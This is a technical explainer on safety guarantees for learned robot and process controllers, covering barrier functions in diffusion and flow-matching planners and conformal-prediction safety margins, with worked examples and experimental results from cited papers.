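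All of this concerns the predicted score. In step 2, $f$ and $g$ have disappeared. The optimiser may move each planned state without regard to its neighbours or to the controls that should produce it. To reach a conclusion about the actual score, one has to assume that the system, or a controller that tracks the plan, reproduces the planned states. Suppose that it does so to within a distance $e$, and that the headroom changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then

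$$b(x_t)\ge b(\hat x_t)-L\,e,$$

where $\hat x_t$ is the planned state and $x_t$ the executed one. The plan therefore needs a headroom of $Le$, but SafeDiffuser brings unsafe states only about as far as the boundary, where the headroom is zero. There, even a small error in the wrong direction breaks the limit.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge a gap between planning and control and suggest a lower-level controller with its own barrier functions. In their maze test, the lowest headroom under a complex constraint was −0.894 for the ordinary diffusion planner and about −0.0000005 for SafeDiffuser, the size of a rounding error. The theorem's guarantee held for the generated path, but each denoising step took 0.106 seconds instead of 0.007.

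### Flow-matching versions

The waypoint-by-waypoint correction can leave some waypoints stuck at the edge of an obstacle while the rest of the path moves on. The finished path then contains a jump that no robot could follow, even though every waypoint is safe.

Yang, Jang and Han (2025), in *SafeFlowMatcher*, address this with flow matching, in which a network learns a velocity field that carries noise to data without fresh randomness at each step. Their method first generates a path with no safety constraint, usually in a single step, and only then corrects it. The correction uses the condition

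$$\nabla b(x_k)^\top v_k+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}(b-\delta)\,|b-\delta|^{\rho}\ge 0,\qquad 0<\rho<1,$$

where $\delta$ is a small required headroom. Near the boundary, a power below one keeps the push from fading as quickly as the violation does, so every waypoint arrives in finite time and the proof needs no lucky noise. An unsafe waypoint needs at most $(\delta-b)^{1-\rho}/(\epsilon(1-\rho))$. With invented values of $\rho=0.5$, $\epsilon=4$, $\delta=0.01$ and a starting headroom of −0.80, that is 0.45 of a sampling run of length 1. (The method may relax the condition early in the correction, and the clock starts when the relaxation ends.)

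In 100 maze trials, between 69% and 100% of the paths from each of three SafeDiffuser variants contained a jump, while none of SafeFlowMatcher's did. SafeFlowMatcher took 0.157 seconds to produce a path with four correction steps, while SafeDiffuser took 9.998 seconds with the same kind of optimiser.

The paper's constraint applies to the "executed path", its term for the sampler's finished output as opposed to the intermediate noisy paths. The method assumes no knowledge of the robot's dynamics, so this guarantee too covers only the predicted safety score.

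### What happened when robots executed the plans

A year later, the same three researchers and a fourth tested how well the guarantee holds in execution in *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (Jang, Ancha and colleagues, 2026). They ran each planner 100 times per task and recorded separately whether the plan met the constraint and whether the simulated robot did. One task was to control a one-legged hopping robot under a height limit. The other was to navigate a warehouse in a physics simulator, where all the learned planners used the same tracking controller. Every planner with a barrier produced plans that met the constraint.

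| Planner (without / with a barrier) | Warehouse violations, without | Warehouse violations, with | Hopper violations, with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser / SafeDiffuser | 25% | 19% | 85% |
| FM / SafeFM | 18% | 19% | 60% |
| FlowMatcher / SafeFlowMatcher | 13% | 11% | 99% |
| StreamingFlow / SafeStreamingFlow | 17% | 1% | 0% |

In the warehouse, a barrier inside the sampler made little difference to what the robot did. The drop from 25% to 19% is within the noise of 100 runs. On the hopper, most of the approved plans were false-safe. (The paper's text gives a range of 46–85% for these hopper results, which does not match its own table.)

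These results come from a paper that introduces a new method and tests its rivals, including an earlier method by the same researchers. SafeFlowMatcher had the highest hopper score in its original paper but the lowest here, so the result may depend heavily on the set-up. However, SafeDiffuser's results in the maze test of *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser*, described earlier, are consistent with it.

SafeStreamingFlow, in the last row of the table, applies the barrier to the control rather than the plan. It predicts only the next state. A simple tracking controller turns that prediction into a control, and an optimiser makes the smallest change to the control that satisfies the barrier condition under the equations of motion. The robot executes the result, measures its new state and repeats the process. Because each cycle starts from a measured state, errors can grow for only a step or two. One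 action took about 7 milliseconds on the hopper, compared with about a second for SafeDiffuser.

The advantage shrinks without the measurements. When SafeStreamingFlow planned a whole lap of a simulated racetrack in advance, all its plans met the constraint, but 20% of the runs broke it. On another track, no runs broke it. The guarantee also requires that a permissible control exist at every step, and Jang and colleagues do not prove that one does. In the largest maze, the optimiser occasionally failed to find a permissible control, and a few runs broke the limit.

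Other methods account for the dynamics during sampling. In *D-SafeMPC*, Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) guide the denoising with barrier functions and refine the plan at each step with model predictive control, which optimises a short plan against a model of the robot. They report better safety and success rates than earlier methods in simulation, and also ran the planner on a physical robot arm. The older *CoBL-Diffusion* (2024) also combines barrier functions with a diffusion planner, but Jang and colleagues class it as a guidance method, and such methods generally have no formal guarantee.

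### Learning the error of the dynamics model

A barrier on the control protects the real system only as well as the equations of motion describe it. Cosner, Sadalski and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety*, use a generative model to learn where those equations are wrong. They write the real system as

$$x_{k+1}=F(x_k,w_k)+d_k,$$

where $F$ is the nominal model and $d_k$ the residual, the difference between the real next state and the predicted one. It resembles the gap, measured over a single step and in states instead of scores. A conditional variational autoencoder, a generative model that is much faster to sample than a diffusion model, learns the distribution of $d_k$ for each state. From its samples the controller computes a mean $\mu(x)$ and a covariance $\Sigma(x)$, and it accepts only controls with

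$$b\left(F(x,w)+\mu(x)\right)-\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{2}\operatorname{tr}\Sigma(x)\ \ge\ r\,b(x),\qquad 0<r<1.$$

The mean corrects the systematic error of $F$. The second term corrects for randomness, with $\lambda_{\max}$ bounding the curvature of $b$. The headroom here is a concave function, so the averaging problem described earlier applies to it.

This guarantee concerns the actual score. If $M$ is the highest possible value of $b$, the probability of leaving the safe region within $K$ steps is at most

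$$1-\frac{b(x_0)}{M}\,r^K.$$

The bound is loose. In a two-second simulated drone flight with $r=0.9975$ and 333 steps per second, $r^K$ is about 0.19 and the bound allows the drone to leave the safe region in 82% of flights. In 100 simulated flights per controller, the drone left the safe region in 11% with the learned distribution, 56% with no correction, and 69% with a network that predicted only a single residual for each state. With a cruder correction that used one fixed mean and covariance for all states, the drone never left the safe region in these flights but flew more conservatively.

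The theorem requires the true mean and covariance, but the controller uses learned ones, so a model error can still invalidate the guarantee. In the simulation, a controller with the true values failed in 32% of flights. The learned version failed less often, which suggests that it overestimated the disturbance, an error that happened to make it safer.

Cosner and colleagues also flew a real drone, after about two minutes of human-piloted training flights for each experiment. They tested each controller in at least 50 drops from about two metres. The uncorrected barrier failed almost at once, while all the corrected ones kept the drone within the limit on average. They then hung an unmodelled 0.55-kilogram load from the drone. The controller could not detect the load's swinging, so the disturbance appeared random. The drone broke the limit with the single-residual network but not with the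 learned distribution. The published averages for that test cover 14 flights, and with no violations in 14 flights, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence.

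## Safety margins from past prediction errors

Conformal prediction sets a safety margin using the errors a model has made on cases with known outcomes. The margin is large enough to exceed most of those errors, so a less accurate model gets a larger margin. The model can be crude and its errors can follow any distribution, whereas the drone guarantee of Cosner and colleagues requires the true mean and covariance of the model's error.

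### How to compute the margin

Split conformal prediction, the most common version, keeps the calibration set separate from the training data. For a final controller, the method works as follows.

1. Collect $n$ cases of the sort that the controller will meet in use.
2. Let the controller plan in each case, and record the predicted score $s(\hat u_i)$.
3. Execute each plan, on the real system or in a reference simulator, and record the actual score $s(u_i)$.
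4. Compute the gaps $g_i=s(u_i)-s(\hat u_i)$ and sort them from smallest to largest.
5. Take the gap with rank $m=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the margin $q$.
6. From then on, accept a new plan only if $s(\hat u)+q\le s_0$.

With $n=1{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the product $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ is 950.95, so the margin is the 951st smallest gap. If that gap is 0.03 in the Burgers task, where the limit is 0.64, a plan with a predicted score of 0.60 passes and one with 0.62 fails.

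These gaps are signed, so an overestimate of danger doesn't enlarge the margin. Sorting absolute errors instead gives an interval around the prediction and usually requires a larger margin. For normal errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, the 95% margin is about 0.082 with signed gaps and 0.098 with absolute ones. If the model overestimates the danger in nearly every case, the signed margin is negative. The procedure then lowers the predictions, and the controller recovers some of the performance lost to the overestimates.

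### Why the margin covers the next case

The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability: reordering the $n$ calibration gaps and the new gap $g_{n+1}$ would not change their joint distribution. Independent cases from the same source satisfy it. Suppose also that no two gaps are equal. If we sort all $n+1$ gaps together, the new one is equally likely to land in each of the $n+1$ places. It is at most $q$ exactly when it lands in one of the first $m$ places. Therefore

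$$P(g_{n+1}\le q)=\frac{m}{n+1}\ge 1-\alpha.$$

In the example this is 951/1,001, or 95.005%. Ties can only raise the probability.

The count uses $n+1$ because the new gap is ranked together with the $n$ past ones. The 950th smallest gap, the obvious choice from 1,000 examples, would cover the next case with probability 950/1,001, slightly under 95%. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) explains the correction another way. Since the new gap is unknown, one adds it to the calibration set as infinity, its worst possible value, and takes the ordinary 95% quantile.

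The proof requires the calibration cases and new cases to be exchangeable, but it does not require the model to be accurate. A controller calibrated in one factory therefore has no guarantee in another, although reweighting the calibration cases can correct for some differences between the two.

### Calibrating on the plans that the controller chooses

Exchangeability also requires the calibration plans to be selected the same way as the plan the controller uses. In the earlier example of the optimizer's curse, a controller sampled 20 candidates with independent errors and took the one with the lowest predicted score. Suppose an engineer computes the margin from randomly sampled plans, which gives 0.082. The chosen plan's gap is the largest of the 20, so it stays within the margin only if all 20 gaps do. The probability of that is $0.95^{20}$, about 36%, instead of the intended 95%.

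The remedy is to treat each complete run of the controller, including the search, as one calibration case. The recorded gaps then include the overestimation of safety that the search causes, and the margin rises to about 0.14. Guidance also causes overestimation, but the guarantee still holds if the calibration plans used the same guidance and settings. The margin is valid only for those settings, so a controller that samples 100 candidates instead of 20 needs a new calibration.

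### What an average guarantee leaves open

The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn, but the engineer has only one. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) gives the distribution of the coverage, which is the probability that the margin from a given calibration set is large enough. For independent cases, it is a beta distribution with parameters $m$ and $n+1-m$. With 1,000 examples, its standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points, so most calibration sets give a coverage between 93.6% and 96.3%, and about 8% give less than 94%. With 19 examples, the margin is the largest gap, and the coverage is below 90% for about one calibration set in seven. An engineer who wants to be 99% confident of at least 95% coverage can use a higher-ranked gap as the margin. With 1,000 examples, the 966th smallest gap is enough.

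The guarantee is also an average over cases. Suppose 90% of tasks are easy and the margin always covers them, while it covers only half of the remaining tasks. Overall coverage is then the guaranteed 95%, but for an operator who works only on the hard tasks, the margin fails half the time. *Design-based conformal prediction* points out that no conformal method can in general guarantee exact coverage for each case. Separate margins for recognisable groups of tasks help, but each group then needs its own calibration set.

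### When the controller refuses most plans

The check in step 6 gives a guarantee about safety. If a plan passes and is nevertheless unsafe, then $s(\hat u)+q\le s_0<s(u)$, so its gap exceeds $q$. That happens with probability at most $\alpha$, so

$$P(\text{accepted and unsafe})\le\alpha .$$

An operator usually wants a different number, the failure rate among the plans that the controller executes. For this,

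$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{P(\text{accepted and unsafe})}{P(\text{accepted})}\le\frac{\alpha}{P(\text{accepted})}.$$

The bound is 5% if the controller accepts every plan and 50% if it accepts 10% of them. Out of 1,000 proposals, the margin may fail for 50, and the theorem allows all 50 to be among the 100 that the controller then executes.

Such a concentration is plausible, given the selection effect described earlier. In the example where every plan has an actual score of 0.70, a plan passes with the 95% margin of 0.082 only if its predicted score is at most 0.558. About 0.2% of plans pass, far fewer than the permitted 5%, and all of them are unsafe.

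*Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develops margins that hold for selected cases. In the simplest version, the engineer fixes a selection rule in advance, such as a predicted score of at most 0.50, and computes the margin only from calibration plans that meet it. Those plans are exchangeable with a new plan that meets the same rule, so the margin covers the new plan with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If one plan in ten meets the rule, only about 100 of 1,000 calibration plans can be used. The rule also can't depend on the margin, which excludes the check in step 6, because the margin decides which plans pass that check.

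### One error for a whole trajectory

A plan covers many time steps, and the margin should hold at all of them at once. The Burgers score is a maximum over the whole trajectory, so a single gap covers every step. Planning for a robot among obstacles requires more detail, namely how far the real position can stray from the planned one, because the obstacles are in different places in each task.

The traditional method uses a union bound. It computes a separate margin at level $\alpha/T$ for each of the $T$ steps in the horizon, so the probability that any of them fails is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and 50 steps, each step has a level of 0.002, and the margin at each step is the second-largest error among 1,000 calibration trajectories. This is far too cautious if the errors at different steps rise and fall together. A trajectory that exceeds the margin at one step then exceeds it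 at all of them, so the real failure rate is 0.2% rather than the 10% the designer was willing to accept.

The alternative is to reduce each calibration trajectory to its largest error, $\max_t\|x_t-\hat x_t\|$, where $x_t$ is the actual state and $\hat x_t$ the predicted one. With 1,000 calibration trajectories, there is a 90% probability that every error in a new trajectory is at most the 901st smallest of these maxima, regardless of how errors at different steps depend on each other.

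This gives every step the same margin, although errors usually grow with time. If the typical error is 0.01 after one step and 0.5 after fifty, a margin of about 0.5 applies from the start and can block a narrow passage that the robot would have cleared easily. Cleaveland and others refine the method by multiplying the error at each step by a weight $w_t$ before taking the maximum, which makes the margin at step $t$ equal to $q/w_t$. An optimiser picks the weights that keep the margins small. It has to use separate trajectories, because weights fitted to the calibration set would make the calibration errors look smaller than errors on new trajectories.

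### Planning in a smaller free space

Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, turn a trajectory margin into a planning method. The robot has an approximate model, and its true dynamics are unknown. For each calibration problem, consisting of a start, a goal and a set of obstacles, they define the error as

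$$R=\sup_{w}\ \max_t\ \|x_t-\hat x_t\|,$$

where the supremum runs over all control sequences $w$ that solve the problem according to the model. The margin $q$ is the usual quantile of these errors. The planner then treats every obstacle as larger by $q$ and the goal region as smaller by $q$ (this is constraint tightening), and solves the resulting problem with the approximate model. If $R\le q$, the real robot stays within $q$ of the plan, so it misses the real obstacles and ends in the real goal.

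Unlike calibrating on chosen plans, using the supremum sets a margin that covers the worst plan for the problem, and therefore whichever plan any planner picks. But nobody can test every control sequence. Natraj and colleagues used ten per problem, all from the same sampling-based planner, so their experiments only approximate the supremum that the proof covers.

The tests used 100 new problems per system, each a square of 25 by 25 units with five round obstacles. Each calibration set also contained 100 problems. One system was a simulated car that moves 5% to 20% more slowly than the model predicts. At 10%, the car is 2 units behind when it should have covered 20, and a margin of 2 shrinks the radius of the goal region from 5 to 3. The other system was a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane, with random disturbances and a neural network as its model.

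For the drone, the share of returned plans that completed the task rose from about 80% at a target coverage of $1-\alpha=0.30$ to 100% at 0.90. The same planner without a margin completed about 55% of the same problems. For both systems, the executed path stayed within the margin more often than the target required, probably in part because calibration used the largest error from ten sequences while the test judged only one. If the ten errors were independent, a margin that covered the largest of them 30% of the time would cover the error of a single new sequence 89% of the time.

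The completion rates count only problems for which the planner found a plan. The theorem does not bound the failure rate on those problems by $\alpha$, because the acceptance-rate argument applies to problems as well as to plans. The difference is small here because the planner found plans for most problems. With at most 100 test plans and no observed failures, the true failure rate could still be 3%, at 95% confidence.

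Calibration is hazardous on real hardware because it requires executing plans made without a safety margin, 1,000 in this design. If these plans failed as often as the drone's baseline did, about 450 would hit something or miss the goal.

### Checking a policy from many starting states

A margin can also serve to certify a policy before anyone uses it. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, train a policy together with a learned model of the dynamics. From a given starting state, the model predicts the state at each step, and a conformal margin around each prediction gives the set of states that the system might reach. If none of these sets touches an unsafe state, the starting state passes. Let $\hat x$ be the share of $N$ randomly drawn starting states that pass. Their theorem bounds the probability of a safe run by

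$$P(\text{safe})\ \ge\ \left(\hat x-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta).$$

The square root allows for chance variation in the sampled starting states, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that this allowance is too small. With the paper's values ($\alpha=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $N=2{,}000$), the square root is 0.03, and the certificate cannot exceed 83% even if every starting state passes.

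The theorem assumes that the margin holds with probability $1-\alpha$ from every starting state, but split conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states. Suppose $\alpha$ is 10% and half of the starting states pass, so $\hat x$ is 50%. Ignoring the sampling terms, the theorem's formula, $\hat x(1-\alpha)$, gives 45% as the share of runs that are both certified and safe. But the margin could fail in 10% of all runs, all starting from states that passed, which would leave only 40%. The average guarantee therefore supports only $\hat x-\alpha$. The two formulas give nearly equal results when almost all starting states pass, which is the case that matters most.

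Ma and colleagues compared their method with five others from safe reinforcement learning in seven simulated settings. They used 100 of their 1,000 calibration trajectories to fit the weights. In a task where a cart balances a pole, their method kept a high certified probability for at least 50 steps, while no other method had a useful certificate beyond 20 steps, or one second. On the drone tasks, two of the other methods matched it in certified safety by learning to hover in place, which earned almost no reward.

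The paper also directly compares the union bound with the weighted maximum. In most settings the two gave almost the same certificate, and on one drone task the union bound did better. Ma and colleagues explain that errors in their trained systems stay similar from step to step, so weighting them helps little. The theoretical advantage of using a single error for the whole trajectory can therefore be small in practice.

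### Bounding an expected loss

A coverage guarantee counts every failure alike, whether 11% of the smoke enters the forbidden region or all of it. Conformal risk control bounds the expected size of the failure. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss in calibration case $i$ when the controller uses the margin $\lambda$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method chooses the smallest margin $\hat\lambda$ with

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)+1\right)\le\alpha ,$$

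and then the expected loss in a new case is at most $\alpha$. With 1,000 cases and $\alpha=0.05$, the calibration losses may add up to 49.05. That leaves room for 49 total failures, or for 490 with a loss of 0.1 each. If the loss is simply 1 when the gap exceeds the margin and 0 otherwise, the rule picks the 951st smallest gap, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that it reduces to split conformal prediction in general.

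The proof compares $\hat\lambda$ with $\lambda^*$, the smallest margin that keeps the average loss over all $n+1$ cases, including the new one, at or below $\alpha$. Since $\lambda^*$ doesn't depend on the order of the cases, exchangeability makes the new case's expected loss under $\lambda^*$ equal to the expected average loss, which is at most $\alpha$. The added 1 in the rule is the worst possible loss in the new case, so $\hat\lambda\ge\lambda^*$. If a larger margin never increases the loss, the expected loss under $\hat\lambda$ is also at most $\alpha$.

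*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that without that last condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever $\alpha$ the user chose. A check that only accepts or refuses finished plans meets the condition if refusals are harmless, because a larger margin only makes it refuse more plans. A planner that looks for a different plan under a larger margin may violate the condition, because the new plan may turn out worse. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes the same difficulty for methods that adjust the policy instead of the check. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one repair, which replaces each loss at a given margin with the highest loss at that margin or any larger one. This restores the guarantee but makes the controller more cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof doesn't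 need the condition if the chosen setting is stable, meaning roughly that adding or removing one calibration case hardly affects the loss.

*CORA* (Feng, Du et al., 2026) applies risk control to AI agents that operate a phone. Given the user's goal and the screen, a network assigns each proposed action, such as a tap on "Send", a harm score between 0 and 1. The agent executes actions that score below a threshold. For each of the others, a second model decides whether to cancel it, reconsider it or ask the user. The loss is 1 if the agent executes a harmful action. Raising the threshold never reduces this loss, so the rule selects the highest threshold that stays within the risk budget.

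On 1,075 held-out actions with a budget of 5%, the rule set the threshold at 0.952. The agent executed 89.95% of the actions, and 2.42% of all actions were both executed and harmful. In a separate test of the second model with the same threshold, 5.67% of all actions were both executed and harmful, which is over budget. The agent also executed more actions in that test (93.3%), presumably because the second model allowed some of the refused ones. The guarantee doesn't cover the second model's decisions.

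The paper describes a budget of 1% as a promise that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. The theorem bounds the share of harmful executed actions among all proposed actions, which is smaller. On the paper's benchmark of 150 harmful tasks, the two figures are 4.37% of all steps and 5.34% of executed steps, on either side of the 5% mark. (People wrote these tasks separately from the calibration data, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them.)

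### How much data a small failure rate needs

The rank $m$ cannot exceed $n$, because there is no 1,001st smallest gap among 1,000. This requires

$$n\ge\frac1\alpha-1 .$$

With fewer examples, the margin is infinite (*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, 2021), so the controller rejects every plan. The last column below applies to a controller that executes a new plan every ten seconds and fails at the maximum allowed rate, $\alpha$.

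| $\alpha$ | Fewest calibration examples | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 3 minutes |
| 0.001 | 999 | 3 hours |
| 0.00001 | 99,999 | 12 days |
| 0.00000001 | 99,999,999 | 32 years |

Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, argue that robots that operate among people need the last row. They estimate that human drivers fail less than once in $10^7$ ten-second periods, while the planning methods they surveyed guaranteed failure rates of 0.001 at best. They then used drone recordings of traffic on German motorways to test whether learned predictions of other drivers could support a failure rate of $10^{-8}$. The test favoured the models, because every test situation had close matches in the training data and the models knew in advance which lane each car would end up in.

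Normal distributions fitted the drivers' behaviour reasonably well down to a failure rate of about 0.01 but badly below it, because drivers occasionally swerve in ways to which a normal distribution assigns almost no probability. Bounds taken directly from the data, without an assumed distribution, also failed at low rates. Ten times as much data made them accurate at rates ten times lower, and extrapolating that trend to a rate of $10^{-8}$ gave a requirement of trillions of kilometres of driving data. All the cars and trucks in the United States drove about five trillion kilometres in 2018. Cheng and colleagues doubt that a cleverer method would need less data, because a known lower bound from learning theory scales in the same way.

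Part of this argument does not apply to conformal prediction, which assumes no particular distribution and has to learn only one number from the calibration set. A hundred million separate ten-second recordings at 100 kilometres per hour add up to about 28 million kilometres, far less than trillions. Much of the difference probably arises because the conformal margin is guaranteed only on average over all traffic, whereas Cheng and colleagues wanted accurate bounds for each traffic situation.

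A margin based on a hundred million recorded cases would have to be as large as the largest prediction error among them, perhaps from a car that suddenly crossed into the next lane. A controller that always left that much room could hardly overtake anyone. Cheng and colleagues had the same problem with their normal model, whose bounds already reached into the neighbouring lanes at a rate of about $10^{-7}$. All hundred million recordings would also have to be exchangeable with future traffic.

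They propose to stop treating people as purely random and to write down rules that road users can rely on, for example that a driver who has signalled to let someone merge won't then speed up to hit them. These rules exclude the rare disasters by assumption, so the learned model only has to predict ordinary behaviour. The guarantee then depends on whether people follow the rules.

The 2026 conformal methods described above allow far higher failure rates. Natraj and colleagues tested values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.7, Ma and colleagues used 0.1, and Feng and colleagues set a budget of 0.05. Getting enough calibration data is easier for a controller of smoke or plasma than for a car, since a simulator can supply cases without endangering anyone. The margin then covers the difference between the model and the simulator, but not any error in the simulator itself.

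## Margins when the controller changes the data it meets

A conformal margin computed from one controller's plans does not protect a different controller, and optimising a controller in effect makes it a different one. After calibration, engineers usually retrain the controller, strengthen its guidance or let it search more candidates, and each change alters the plans it proposes. The margin itself can also alter them, because a controller that must keep its predicted score 0.08 below the limit looks for different plans from one that must keep it 0.03 below.

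Suppose an engineer calibrates a Burgers controller's safety margin on recorded control sequences, which require no new runs, and then applies it to plans from a guided diffusion model. The gaps between predicted and actual scores are likely to be larger for these plans, because they differ from the recordings and the controller selects them for their low predicted scores. In the maze experiments of *CriticJEPA*, the model's predictions were about nine times as optimistic for plans from gradient search as for recorded actions. A margin based on the recordings would probably have been far too small for the search.

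*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of change feedback covariate shift. Its main example is an engineer who trains a model on measured proteins and uses it to design a better one. Exchangeability fails for two reasons, each sufficient on its own. The new protein comes from a different distribution than the measured ones, and it depends on them, because different measurements would have led to a different design.

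### Weighting the past errors

If the engineer knows how the new plans differ from the calibration plans, weights on the past errors can correct for the difference. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, developed this method, weighted conformal prediction. Let a case $c=(x,w)$ consist of a situation $x$ and the control sequence $w$ chosen for it. Calibration cases have density $p(c)$ and the new case has density $\tilde p(c)$. The likelihood ratio

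$$\omega(c)=\frac{\tilde p(c)}{p(c)}$$

is 2 for a case that the new controller makes twice as likely. If the situations still come from the same source, it depends only on how likely each controller is to choose $w$ in situation $x$.

The method assumes that the distribution of gaps for a given case, with density $h(g\mid c)$, does not change. Retraining the controller does not violate this assumption, but a worn valve does, because the same plan then has a different outcome.

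To derive the weights, imagine all $n+1$ cases and their gaps in one pile, with no record of which case is new. If case $i$ is the new one, the density of the whole pile is

$$\tilde p(c_i)\,h(g_i\mid c_i)\prod_{j\ne i}p(c_j)\,h(g_j\mid c_j)=\omega(c_i)\prod_{j=1}^{n+1}p(c_j)\,h(g_j\mid c_j).$$

The product on the right is the same for every $i$, so the probability that case $i$ is the new one is

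$$p_i=\frac{\omega(c_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n+1}\omega(c_j)}.$$

Ordinary conformal prediction gives every case the same probability, $1/(n+1)$. Here case $i$ has probability $p_i$ instead. The margin is the smallest $q$ for which the calibration errors up to $q$ have a total probability of at least $1-\alpha$. The new case's error is still unknown, so the method places its probability, $p_{n+1}$, at infinity.

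Take nine calibration errors, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.09, with $\alpha=0.2$. The margin must then cover 80% of the mass.

| Weights | Total weight | Mass up to 0.07 | Mass up to 0.08 | Mass up to 0.09 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on every case | 10 | 70% | 80% | 90% | 0.08 |
| 2 on the two largest errors, 1 on all else | 12 | 58% | 75% | 92% | 0.09 |
| 5 on the new case, 1 on all else | 14 | 50% | 57% | 64% | infinite |

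In the second row, the new controller is more likely to choose the kind of plan that had large errors, so the margin grows. In the third row, the new plan is five times as likely under the new controller as under the old one. The nine errors together have only 64% of the mass, so no finite margin reaches 80% and the controller must reject the plan.

The margin therefore varies from plan to plan. It is finite only if

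$$\omega(c_{n+1})\le\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega(c_i).$$

With nine calibration cases of weight 1 and $\alpha=0.2$, the new plan's weight can be at most 2.25. With 1,000 calibration cases of average weight 1 and $\alpha=0.05$, the limit is about 53.

### Where the old data offer no evidence

The theorem requires the new distribution to lie within the support of the old one, so the new controller may propose only plans that the calibration controller could have proposed. If the calibration plans never used a force above 1 and the new controller uses 1.5, the likelihood ratio is infinite, and reweighting the old errors cannot measure how wrong the model is about such plans.

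Deterministic controllers usually fail this condition. Each always chooses the same plan in a given situation, so two of them overlap only where they choose exactly the same plan. Random sampling gives a generative controller some overlap with its predecessor, but strong guidance can concentrate its plans in a region that the predecessor rarely reached.

The likelihood ratio is rarely known, so Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish old cases from new ones. If the classifier assigns a case the probability $\hat p$ of being new, that case's weight is proportional to $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$. Training the classifier requires a sample of new cases but not their outcomes, so the engineer can generate new plans without executing them.

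They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with five input variables and a target coverage of 90%. They resampled the test data to make some conditions more common than in the calibration data. Over 5,000 random splits, average coverage was 82.2% without weights, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights.

Estimating a ratio over five variables is much easier than over the 1,792 spatial values that the smoke controller sets. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that correct coverage depends on knowing the ratio exactly or approximating it well. An estimate can also hide a failure of the support condition. For about 2% of the aerofoil cases, one classifier gave a probability of 1 that the case was new, which implied an infinite weight. Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, so the odds could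 not exceed 99. In a controller, the same limits could give a finite margin to a plan that the exact method would reject.

Uneven weights also waste data. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\omega(c_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i\omega(c_i)^2}.$$

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 calibration plans have a weight of 0.1 and the other 100 have a weight of 9.1. Together they carry about as much information as 121 equally weighted plans, so coverage varies more from one calibration set to the next than it would with 1,000 equally weighted plans. In the aerofoil test, ordinary conformal prediction using only the effective number of examples had almost the same spread in coverage as the weighted method.

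### When the margin shapes the plans

Weighted conformal prediction assumes that the new distribution is fixed in advance. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that this rules out a distribution that depends on the particular calibration data drawn. A controller that searches for a plan with $s(\hat u)+q\le s_0$ violates the assumption, because the margin $q$ is computed from those data. Different calibration errors would have produced a different margin, and the controller would have chosen different plans.

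Fannjiang and colleagues solve the problem for a model that trains on the data and then proposes a design. For each possible outcome of the new design, they add that outcome to the data as if they had measured it. They then leave out each old case in turn, retrain on the rest, and calculate how likely the design procedure would have been to propose the omitted case. They divide this probability by the case's original probability to get its weight. An outcome stays in the prediction set if its error is not too large relative to the weighted errors.

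The resulting set has the promised coverage for any model, but a naive implementation needs about 100,000 retrainings for 1,000 cases and 100 possible outcomes. The design procedure also has to be fixed beforehand. *Conformal Policy Control* notes that an engineer who uses such sets to choose among policies creates a further dependence on the data, which invalidates the guarantee.

A simpler way to break the loop is to use separate margins for planning and checking. The engineer first fixes a planning margin, say 0.10, so that the controller searches for plans with predicted scores at least 0.10 below the limit. Calibration runs with this setting then give a conformal margin $q$ for the final check. The plans do not depend on $q$, so the usual proof applies. If $q$ is 0.09, every plan that meets the planning margin passes the check. If $q$ is 0.12, plans with predicted scores less than 0.12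 below the limit fail. The engineer can raise the planning margin to avoid these failures, but must then calibrate again with fresh data.

### Corrections for selecting among candidates

In the earlier example of a controller with 20 candidates, selection alone cut the coverage of a 95% margin of 0.082 to about 36%.

One correction is to use a margin that covers all $N$ candidates at once. In each calibration case, the engineer executes every candidate from the same starting situation and records only the largest gap. The margin is the usual quantile of these largest gaps. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, all $N$ candidates in a new case have gaps no larger than this margin. It therefore covers whichever candidate the controller picks, even if the controller uses the margin to pick it. In the example this margin is 0.14. Calibrating on 1,000 cases takes 20,000 executions, and the engineer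 must be able to restore the starting state for each one, which in practice requires a simulator.

A union bound needs only one random candidate per case. The engineer computes the margin at level $\alpha/N$, here 0.0025, which requires at least 399 cases. With independent normal errors, the margin is again about 0.14. If the candidates share most of their errors, the largest gap and the first margin both shrink, but the union-bound margin stays the same.

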